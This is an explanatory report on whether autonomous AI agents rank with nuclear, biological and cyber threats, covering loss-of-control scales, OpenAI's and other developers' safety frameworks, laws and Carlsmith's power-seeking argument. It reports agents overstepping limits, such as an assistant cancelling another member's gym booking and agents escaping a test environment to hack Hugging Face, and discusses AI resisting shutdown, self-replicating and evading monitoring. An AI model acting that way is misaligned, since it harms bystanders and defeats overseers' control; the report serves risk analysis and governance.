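# Whether the risk from autonomous AI agents is comparable to nuclear, biological and cyber threats

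## What is compared and how severity is measured

Researchers disagree about whether autonomous AI agents are among the worst dangers people face. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and others signed a statement that called for the risk of extinction from AI to get the same priority as nuclear war and pandemics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Test for humans*. But in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, called pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom".

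An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little or no human approval of each. *'We need to slow down'* (Indian Express, 2026) describes an everyday case from Australia, in which a user asked an AI assistant to get a place in a gym class. The assistant, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw and Anthropic's model Claude, found weaknesses in the gym's booking system. It reportedly cancelled another member's reservation to move its user up the waiting list, although the user had never asked it to do that.

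*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) distinguishes three levels of autonomy. The highest covers only systems that can develop their own objectives and work without responsible human oversight. The gym assistant was well below that level, since its user set its goal and only its method was unexpected.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. An attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to probe the systems and map the networks. The attacker set the tasks and left the AI to work out the steps, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*. The AI acted with a good deal of autonomy, but this was still misuse because a person intended the break-in.

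An accident is harm that nobody intended, like the lost gym place. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes accidents from misuse by intent alone and treats who or what acted (a human, an AI, or both) separately. This is useful because it allows a system's autonomy to be assessed independently of whether anyone intended the harm.

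The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations guided the report, which classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability and separate from malicious use. According to the report, loss of control is more likely if a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend.

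The boundaries between these risks are unclear. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, in which case misuse would lead to loss of control. People could also lose control gradually, without any system misbehaving, as they rely on AI for more and more decisions. Chin treats this gradual loss as a separate risk from sudden loss.

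Autonomy risk is the risk of serious harm from an agent acting beyond or against the intentions of the people responsible for it. It includes serious accidents with agents and, in severe cases, loss of control, but it excludes the Mexican break-in.

### Two comparisons that people confuse

Calling autonomous AI agents "as dangerous as nuclear war" can mean that they are as dangerous as nuclear war itself, or only as dangerous as the added chance of nuclear war that AI creates, which is a much lower bar.

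A 2024 RAND report for the US Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency compared the overall risks from AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts over the next 30 years. This kind of comparison includes all severe pandemics, whether or not computers played a part. Elon Musk made the same kind of comparison in 2014, when he wrote that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

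Bengio and colleagues make a narrower comparison, because their chapter on biological and chemical risks covers the help AI gives to people who want such weapons and excludes natural outbreaks and existing stockpiles. Chin's list is narrow in the same way. The relevant quantity is the danger with AI minus the danger without it. Nobody can observe the same years without AI, so every estimate of this difference relies on judgement.

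The two answers can differ widely in the nuclear case. RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that strict safeguards in command and control systems meant AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). They added that this could change if militaries build AI into the chain of decisions, or if an AI system gains unauthorised access. RAND researchers have also judged it unlikely that AI would directly trigger a major war, since deterrence and crisis management still restrain leaders. On this view, AI for now adds little to the danger already posed by the warheads and the people who could order their use.

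Suppose, hypothetically, that nuclear war has a 5% chance over 30 years, that AI accounts for 0.1 percentage points of this, and that an equally severe loss of control over AI agents has a 1% chance over the same period. The risk from loss of control is then one fifth of the total risk of nuclear war, but ten times the part that AI adds. Two people using these figures could therefore disagree about which risk is larger because one counts all nuclear risk and the other counts only AI's contribution to it.

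AI's contribution to biological and cyber threats is harder to dismiss than its contribution to the nuclear threat. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The Straits Times reports RAND's counterargument that turning such knowledge into a working weapon still takes specialised expertise and laboratory skill. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. The risk from autonomous AI could therefore be greater than what AI adds to the nuclear threat but smaller than what it adds to the biological and cyber threats.

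### Severity, likelihood and expected harm

Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, counting deaths, losses and how hard it is to stop or undo. Likelihood is the probability that it happens within a stated period. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by the size of the harm. People often quote percentages without giving the period, but a 1% chance per year is a much higher risk than a 1% chance in 30 years.

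Here is an invented example, in which both dangers cover the same period:

| Invented danger | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| B | 0.01% | 1 billion | 100,000 |

Suppose danger A is a hundred times more likely than danger B, but B is a thousand times more severe. B's expected harm is then ten times larger. A planner who wants to know what will probably go wrong should look at A first, and one who wants to prevent the most deaths on average should look at B first.

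This result is sensitive to the estimate of B's likelihood, though. If the true likelihood is 0.001%, the two dangers tie at 10,000 expected deaths, and below that A has the higher expected toll. When an event has never happened, there is no record we could use to distinguish a likelihood of 0.01% from one of 0.001%. Much of the dispute over autonomous agents stems from this uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and analysts who spoke to ABC News for *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) disagreed sharply about how likely it is.

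A single death toll also doesn't show the spread of possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of the most advanced AI, argues that each class of AI catastrophe may have its own distribution of losses, and that the tails of those distributions (the rare, very large losses) are unknown. If the tail is thick, most of the expected harm lies in outcomes that an estimate based on a typical disaster leaves out. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology because its typical effects look governable but its worst ones may be irreversible.

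For the most severe outcomes, Chin uses "catastrophic" to mean widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and "existential" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Laws and expert surveys set different thresholds for catastrophe, so the word can refer to very different losses.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built a scale specifically for loss of control, with two axes, severity and persistence. They use severity in a narrower sense, to mean how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both keeping the AI system from further unintended actions and halting the process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, without having to stand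 the fallen ones back up. An event can therefore do permanent damage and still score low on persistence if someone can stop it quickly.

The two axes give three degrees:

| Degree | Meaning | Boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | A coding agent wipes a company's database after an instruction to change nothing |
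| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems; hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the systems offline |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate economic losses. After plotting these, they took the lower boundary, between deviation and bounded loss of control, from a 2011 US government risk assessment. Under that assessment, a cyberattack on data was a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more, a threshold they adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was low enough to count as deviation,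 and the smallest estimated loss was about $30 billion. They infer that writers reserve the term "loss of control" for large harms and that events seen so far do not qualify.

In their plot, Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and they give each scenario the same cost on both axes. Every point therefore falls on the diagonal, so the plot cannot show a scenario that ranks higher on persistence than on severity. This limits the ranking, because some people worry most about a scenario of that kind, in which AI systems take control permanently but few people die at first. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, relies on this scenario and argues that people who have lost control will probably not get it back, so an AI system would have no need to hurry. Stix and colleagues leave out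 such disempowerment because they consider its cost too uncertain to estimate. They also give no likelihoods, so calculating expected harm from their scale requires figures from elsewhere.

The scale helps show where the two sides are discussing different degrees of severity. Those who rank autonomy with the worst threats usually mean strict loss of control, or bounded loss of control at the scale of a war or a pandemic. The 2023 statement is about extinction. Those who rank autonomy lower because people can supervise agents tend to argue from deviations, which are errors that someone notices and reverses. Vermeer's doubts concern the strict degree. So do those of Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on frontier risks and who told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". Doubts about extinction don't apply to bounded loss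 of control, which is the degree in two thirds of the priced scenarios.

Real incidents so far are hard to rate above "deviation" on Apollo Research's scale. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment, and about 700 of them had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. This would still count as a deviation unless the losses passed $1.4 billion, though Stix and colleagues say some deviations may be early warnings of the higher degrees.

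### A threat of its own, or something that enlarges the others

A ranking of risks can list autonomy as a separate threat or treat it as a factor that increases nuclear, biological and cyber threats. Published lists do both. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a separate category for agents that resist correction, copy themselves or gather resources beyond their task, and describes the risk as growing with the autonomy that people grant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists agency and self-replication as dangerous capabilities, separate from biological and cyber misuse, which makes them closer to contributors to harm than to harms themselves. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, takes both approaches, stating that autonomy may massively amplify AI's impact and that irreversible loss of control is also a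 danger in its own right.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, combines autonomous action, cyber operations and bioengineering in a single category of "low-probability but high-impact" risks. Because all three share one score, readers cannot tell from it whether the experts fear agents more than pathogens.

The choice can reverse a ranking with no change in the facts. Take four invented routes by which AI adds 100 expected deaths:

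| Invented route | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| People release a pathogen with AI's help | 35 |
| An agent makes and releases a pathogen against its developers' intentions | 25 |
| People carry out cyberattacks with AI's help | 25 |
| An agent carries out a cyberattack against its developers' intentions | 15 |

Sorted by cause, autonomy accounts for the most deaths, with 40, followed by biological misuse with 35 and cyber misuse with 25. Sorting the same deaths by weapon gives 60 for biology and 40 for cyber, with no separate category for autonomy. Adding a line of 40 for autonomy to the totals by weapon would therefore count 40 deaths twice.

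*Dark Speculation* sorts risks by weapon or target. Its biological class includes the autonomous design of new pathogens, and its military class includes unauthorised control of nuclear arsenals. On cyberattack, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues against treating AI as a mere multiplier of existing practice, because software agents can copy themselves and strike without fuel, munitions or maintenance. The reply from Existential Risk Observatory brings out another problem with sorting by weapon. An AI system with lasting control over people could order some of them to kill the rest, and a list of pathogens, warheads and hacks would leave out that risk.

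## Where company frameworks and laws place autonomy

AI companies and lawmakers both have to decide which risks to manage first. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Developers broadly agree that biological, chemical and cyber threats belong in these frameworks, but they have found autonomy harder to place. OpenAI has changed where autonomy sits in its framework more than once and has published its reasons.

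### OpenAI's first list

The trial version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, December 2023) tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in each category. It would release a model only if every score was medium or below with safeguards in place, and it would stop developing a model if any score was still critical. The same thresholds applied to autonomy as to the other three categories, so a model with no dangerous skill in biology or hacking could still be held back because of its autonomy.

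The grades for autonomy ran as follows:

| Grade | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone instructs it to |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as a rented cloud server, or do well-specified coding tasks on a small practice project |
| High | Do open-ended machine learning work on a company's real code that would be a significant step towards improving itself |
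| Critical | Survive and copy itself in the outside world at a profit with minimal instruction, or smuggle itself out past current security, or do AI research with no human help |

OpenAI gave two reasons for tracking autonomy. The first is that autonomy enlarges other threats, because it lets people run large-scale misuse that adapts to changing conditions and evades attempts to shut it down. The second is that autonomy is a threat of its own, because a model needs it to escape, improve itself or gather resources.

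### Why autonomy lost its place in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the trial version. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company fully tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI means by it |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm |
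| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it |

Biological and chemical capabilities qualified as "Tracked Categories", as did cybersecurity. OpenAI split the old autonomy category into three parts, and only AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category. The other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation, became "Research Categories", which the company studies without setting formal thresholds. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is its ability to survive, copy itself,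 resist shutdown and pay for its own operation. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Research Categories and removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI's stated reason was that the threat models for the two forms of autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature". A threat model explains in detail how a capability would lead to severe harm, with levels that testers can check. OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria autonomy had failed, but it was probably measurability. It described Research Categories as capabilities that need more work before they can be measured rigorously, or that cause no direct harm but could weaken other safeguards. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described Tracked Categories as areas with mature evaluations. An immature threat model also leaves the causal path to harm vague, which weakens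 the case that the harm is plausible.

OpenAI said that both forms of autonomy could qualify for tracking later, and it did not argue that the harm from autonomy would be too small or easy to undo.

A rule about measurability is reasonable for a company that has to decide whether to release a model next month, because a threshold that nobody can test for will either never trigger or trigger arbitrarily. But the rule favours threats that people already know how to test for, which makes the framework a poor guide to how dangerous each threat is. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear risk down because a working weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and because nobody can fully study the problem outside classified settings. None of these reasons suggests that a nuclear explosion would do less damage than a cyberattack.

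The demotion was also only partial. OpenAI kept self-improvement, a route to loss of control, in the top group with biological and cyber threats. It did so because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities seemed plausible, new and potentially irremediable. Self-improvement becomes Critical when AI research is fully automated. One sign would be a model that helps produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI says it worries that its oversight would then fall behind, with risks to "maintaining human control of the AI system itself".

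OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication also obscures some of the risk from autonomy by counting it under other categories. A model meets the definition only if it can cause severe harm without using any capability that OpenAI already tracks, so an agent that spread by hacking into servers would count under cybersecurity. If a model did meet the definition, OpenAI plans to promote replication to a Tracked Category.

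### The dispute of February 2026

Autonomy is also part of the thresholds for the tracked categories. A model is Critical in biology if it can take a biological threat through the full production cycle "without human intervention", and Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model can also reach Critical in either category by another route, such as helping an expert develop a new pathogen. High, the level below Critical, covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

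In February 2026 a dispute broke out over when a model at this level needs safeguards against misalignment. The relevant entry in OpenAI's 2025 framework describes two dangers. People could use the model to automate and scale up ordinary cyberattacks, or the model could get past OpenAI's monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and so damage the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI introduces the second danger with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Beside that danger, the entry lists the safeguards OpenAI requires, including protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company.

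On the narrow reading, misalignment safeguards address the second danger, so they are required only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. On the broad reading, they are required as soon as a model reaches High in cybersecurity, because the list of required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy as a condition. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy gives the broad reading some support because it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, although requiring a report is weaker than requiring the safeguards themselves.

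The wording allows both readings, but the narrow one makes a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had set no formal threshold. OpenAI had made long-range autonomy a Research Category because the threat model was immature. Under the narrow reading, a company could keep using a strong hacking model internally while its staff argued about whether the model was autonomous enough for the safeguard to apply.

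Cyber is the only category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that triggers safeguards against misaligned models inside the company at the High level. Partly for this reason, the cyber thresholds were the main concern in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary that welcomed the attention to such models but expressed moderate worry about the thresholds in general. A model that reached High in self-improvement would need only tighter security.

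### The rewrite announced in August 2026

The 2025 framework also did not yet specify safeguards for Critical, its highest level. If a model reached that level in any tracked category, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In the summer of 2026, the company found that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

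On 18 August, a few weeks after its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework so that it covers monitoring, alignment and security together, during training as well as after release. Axios called this a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and pointed out that most of the framework dates from 2023.

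On 1 September OpenAI was still using the old thresholds. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity, on the grounds that it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The highest rating OpenAI had given any model therefore depended partly on how much the model could do alone, although long-range autonomy itself was still only a Research Category.

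OpenAI's new approach gives misalignment a larger role by requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, whereas the 2025 framework ties misalignment safeguards mainly to a model's score in another category. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release.

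OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new edition of the Preparedness Framework yet. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. It is unclear whether this will be the revised Preparedness Framework or a separate document. OpenAI has changed how it handles autonomous models faster than it has changed its published list, and it hasn't said whether long-range autonomy will return to the tracked group.

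### What other developers agree on

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on three kinds of threat: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third covers AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

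Every Frontier Model Forum member's framework included at least two of the three domains (CBRN, cyber and autonomy), so a company could be part of the consensus without covering autonomy. The Forum wrote that CBRN and cyber threats have historical precedents, but that the risks from autonomous behaviour are "entirely novel" and lack established methods of assessment.

OpenAI had given much the same reason two months earlier for moving two forms of autonomy to a lower group. The Forum instead kept autonomy in the top group, with a caveat. The two positions differ less in practice, because the Forum's third domain includes self-improvement, which OpenAI still tracked.

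According to the Forum, safety frameworks are most useful for risks with four features. The model must add danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to that harm, and the harm must be sudden or potentially irreversible. These criteria resemble OpenAI's, except that the Forum leaves out measurability. The Forum also says a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. Autonomy meets the Forum's criteria more easily than it meets OpenAI's.

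The first of these features raises the question of what to compare a model with. The companies answered it differently in June 2025:

| Company | What it compared a model's danger with |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Other publicly available research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline for the first assessment, with room to reconsider safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
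| Google | Other widely available models, when it considered adjusting security levels |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other companies' frontier models |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including models that anyone can download |
| OpenAI | The tools of about 2021, with room to adjust safeguards if a rival released a comparable system with weaker ones |

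These baselines fit misuse better than autonomy. To judge whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, testers can give one group the model and another a search engine, then compare the results. An agent that escapes its developers' control and acts on its own has no obvious counterpart among the tools of 2021, so nearly all of the danger it poses is added by AI.

A baseline that moves with the market can also lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If every company compares its new model with rivals' latest models, each release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising. This could happen with autonomy too once many capable agents are on sale, because a slightly more autonomous agent would seem to add little.

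### What the law requires

Loss of control has a firmer place in law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU AI Act, names four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines to include some harm that AI systems do on their own. By contrast, a framework that a group of US senators proposed in 2024 covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks.

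In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework has the same four categories as the EU code and defines loss of control as the risk that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition covers models that evade the control of their developer or user, and models that autonomously do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

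This legal concept of loss of control is wider than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which applies only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that stole money on its own would meet OpenAI's description of the conduct even if its developer could switch it off the same day.

OpenAI assigns models to tiers in three of the four categories. The highest tiers are:

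| Category | What a model in the highest tier can do |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or take a biological threat through the whole production cycle without human help |
| Cyber offence | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and run new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Loss of control | Outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, work alone for long periods, and hide well enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

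All three are "Tier 3", but the CBRN and cyber tiers name a weapon or an attack, while the loss-of-control tier describes general skill and stealth without specifying what the model would do with them. A model could reach the loss-of-control tier and never harm anyone if it had no inclination to evade control. A model in the top CBRN tier also harms nobody unless someone uses it to make a weapon, but it is clear how that could lead to mass death.

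OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement, and expects that they may change substantially. This matches its 2025 position. The company now lists loss of control beside the other threats in its document for regulators, but it hasn't claimed that the methods for assessing it are as developed as those for the other threats.

### How much harm counts

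Documents also differ widely on how much harm counts as catastrophic. The Frontier Model Forum found no standard number across the industry. It gave tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage and cited the UK government's National Risk Register as a comparison.

| Document | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
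| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" level | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds of damage |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, from a single incident |

The damage threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more than a hundred times the legal threshold used in its Governance Framework. The legal threshold is also slightly below the $1.4 billion at which an event rises above "deviation", the mildest class on Apollo Research's loss-of-control scale. An agent that caused $1.2 billion of damage would therefore meet the Governance Framework's threshold for catastrophic risk but still be a "deviation" on Apollo's scale, and the damage would be far too small to meet the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

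Autonomy qualifies much more easily under the lower threshold. A runaway agent could plausibly do $1 billion of damage to a few large companies without any weapon, but killing thousands of people without one would be much harder. So a law that lists loss of control beside biological weapons may be aimed at a far smaller event than the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had in mind.

### What a place on the list means

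Persuasion is the clearest evidence that including a risk on these lists does not measure how dangerous it is. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the criteria, which are designed for severe harm. A year later OpenAI listed harmful manipulation beside CBRN weapons in its Governance Framework, a document written to satisfy legal requirements. OpenAI had not said that manipulation had become as deadly as a pathogen. It still called its approach exploratory and preferred to monitor for manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand.

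OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its first framework grouped risks partly for "operational efficiencies", since each category could then have its own specialists, tests and safeguards. It called its thresholds speculative. All four categories had the same grades and the same rules for stopping a release, but OpenAI had not calculated that the risks were equally likely or equally deadly.

More recently, OpenAI has said that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. A real comparison would need estimates of this kind, but OpenAI's published tiers describe capabilities without giving probabilities or death tolls. The Frontier Model Forum reports that estimates of extreme AI risk are mostly qualitative across the industry, and that the existing numbers often come from consulting experts because there is little historical data.

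A company or legislature that lists autonomy beside biological and cyber threats has judged the risk serious enough to need managing, but it has not measured the risks and found them equal. Leaving autonomy off is equally weak evidence that the risk is small, as OpenAI's decision to move nuclear weapons down its own list shows.

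## The case for ranking autonomous agents with the worst threats

No autonomous agent has yet caused a disaster on the scale of a war or a pandemic. The case for ranking agents with nuclear, biological and cyber threats therefore depends on an argument about what more capable agents would do. Some of the scientists who developed modern AI accept that argument, as do several executives of companies that sell AI.

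### Who makes the case, and what they claim

The best-known version of this case is the 2023 extinction statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", and they named pandemics and nuclear war as other risks that threaten whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

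In its headline, the Center put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement itself is weaker because, like the company frameworks, it sets a priority without comparing how large the dangers are. It also ranks AI as a whole with the worst threats, which leaves open how much of the danger comes from agents acting on their own. When Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, listed ways AI could do harm on this scale, he included people using it to create bioweapons, as Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*.

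In September 2026, Hinton argued that AI could turn on people even if nobody used it maliciously, because it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", according to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that helps achieve a final one. For example, an agent might work out that it can't finish a project if someone switches it off, and so try to prevent that. It could harm people without being hostile to them if it put its goal ahead of their well-being.

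In November Hinton compared the agents' break-in at Hugging Face with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania (Mediafax, *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*). He expected AI's equivalent of Chernobyl by the end of 2027, meaning an AI attack that causes a huge power cut or paralyses the financial system for a week. The Hungarian news site 444 reported that he thought people would recover from such an event, and that it would bring world leaders to their senses. Hinton said he was not a "doomer", but later that month he warned that "alien beings" now being built could threaten humanity (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

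Hinton's nuclear comparison is about warnings. Three Mile Island did little harm outside the plant, but it showed people that a worse accident was possible. The attack Hinton expects in the near term, which would stop payments for a week, would be far worse than anything agents have done so far but much milder than extinction. On Apollo Research's scale, it would be a bounded loss of control if no person had ordered it, and misuse if someone had.

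Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had made a similar list in January in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which according to Semafor included AI seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression and individuals making bioweapons.

Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies must slow down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he feared "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he thought would have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable and no better aligned. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

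Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so, but he does not want to halt development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good choices can make the risks "very small" and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposes mandatory tests covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, with regulators able to block a model. So he treats loss of control as the same class of danger as a biological weapon, but thinks developers and governments can still largely prevent it.

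Other executives have drawn similar comparisons. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI could advance faster than people can monitor it, and Hassabis called in October for security practices like those of the biological and nuclear sectors, as Rai reported in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. These executives know the systems well, but they have a commercial interest in how powerful their products appear. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype.

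Bengio's recent work is more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, calls the likelihood of losing control uncertain. He also sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The Consensus describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of loss of control and an existing practical problem for safety testing (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

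### Carlsmith's argument, step by step

Quotations from eminent people don't show how an agent would get from a misplaced goal to a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke that path into steps, so that readers can see which ones they doubt. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the period before 2070 and is concerned with AI systems that have three properties:

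- They beat the best people at some of the skills that bring power, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
- They form plans and carry them out, using a model of how the world works.
- Their model is good enough to show what they could achieve with more power over people.

The argument then has six steps, and each assumes that the earlier ones hold:

| Step | Claim | What the claim needs |
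|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | All three properties together |
| 2 | People will have good reasons to build and use them | Agents that plan must be more useful than tools that only respond |
| 3 | Systems that never seek power against people's wishes will be far harder to make than ones that do but still look worth using | A large gap in difficulty |
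| 4 | Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage | Real situations that give them a motive and an opening |
| 5 | Their power will grow until people have lost control of their future for good | Every attempt at correction must fail |
| 6 | This loss will be an existential catastrophe | A judgement about the value of what people would lose |

The second step is perhaps the easiest to accept. Asked whether he would stop AI development if he could, Hinton answered that "it's not like nuclear weapons, which are only good for bad things" (NDTV, *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs*, 2025). A hospital, for example, might have many uses for a capable agent but none for a warhead. People are already adopting weaker agents quickly. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that releases of agents accelerated sharply in 2025, and that OpenClaw and its offshoots became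 the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

Step 3 is the claim that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem worth using. However hard alignment is, the claim would be false if unsafe systems were equally hard to build or obviously not worth using. The danger comes from unsafe systems that seem good enough to release. In a restatement of this step, Carlsmith adds that the people deciding whether to release a system may not know about this difference in difficulty.

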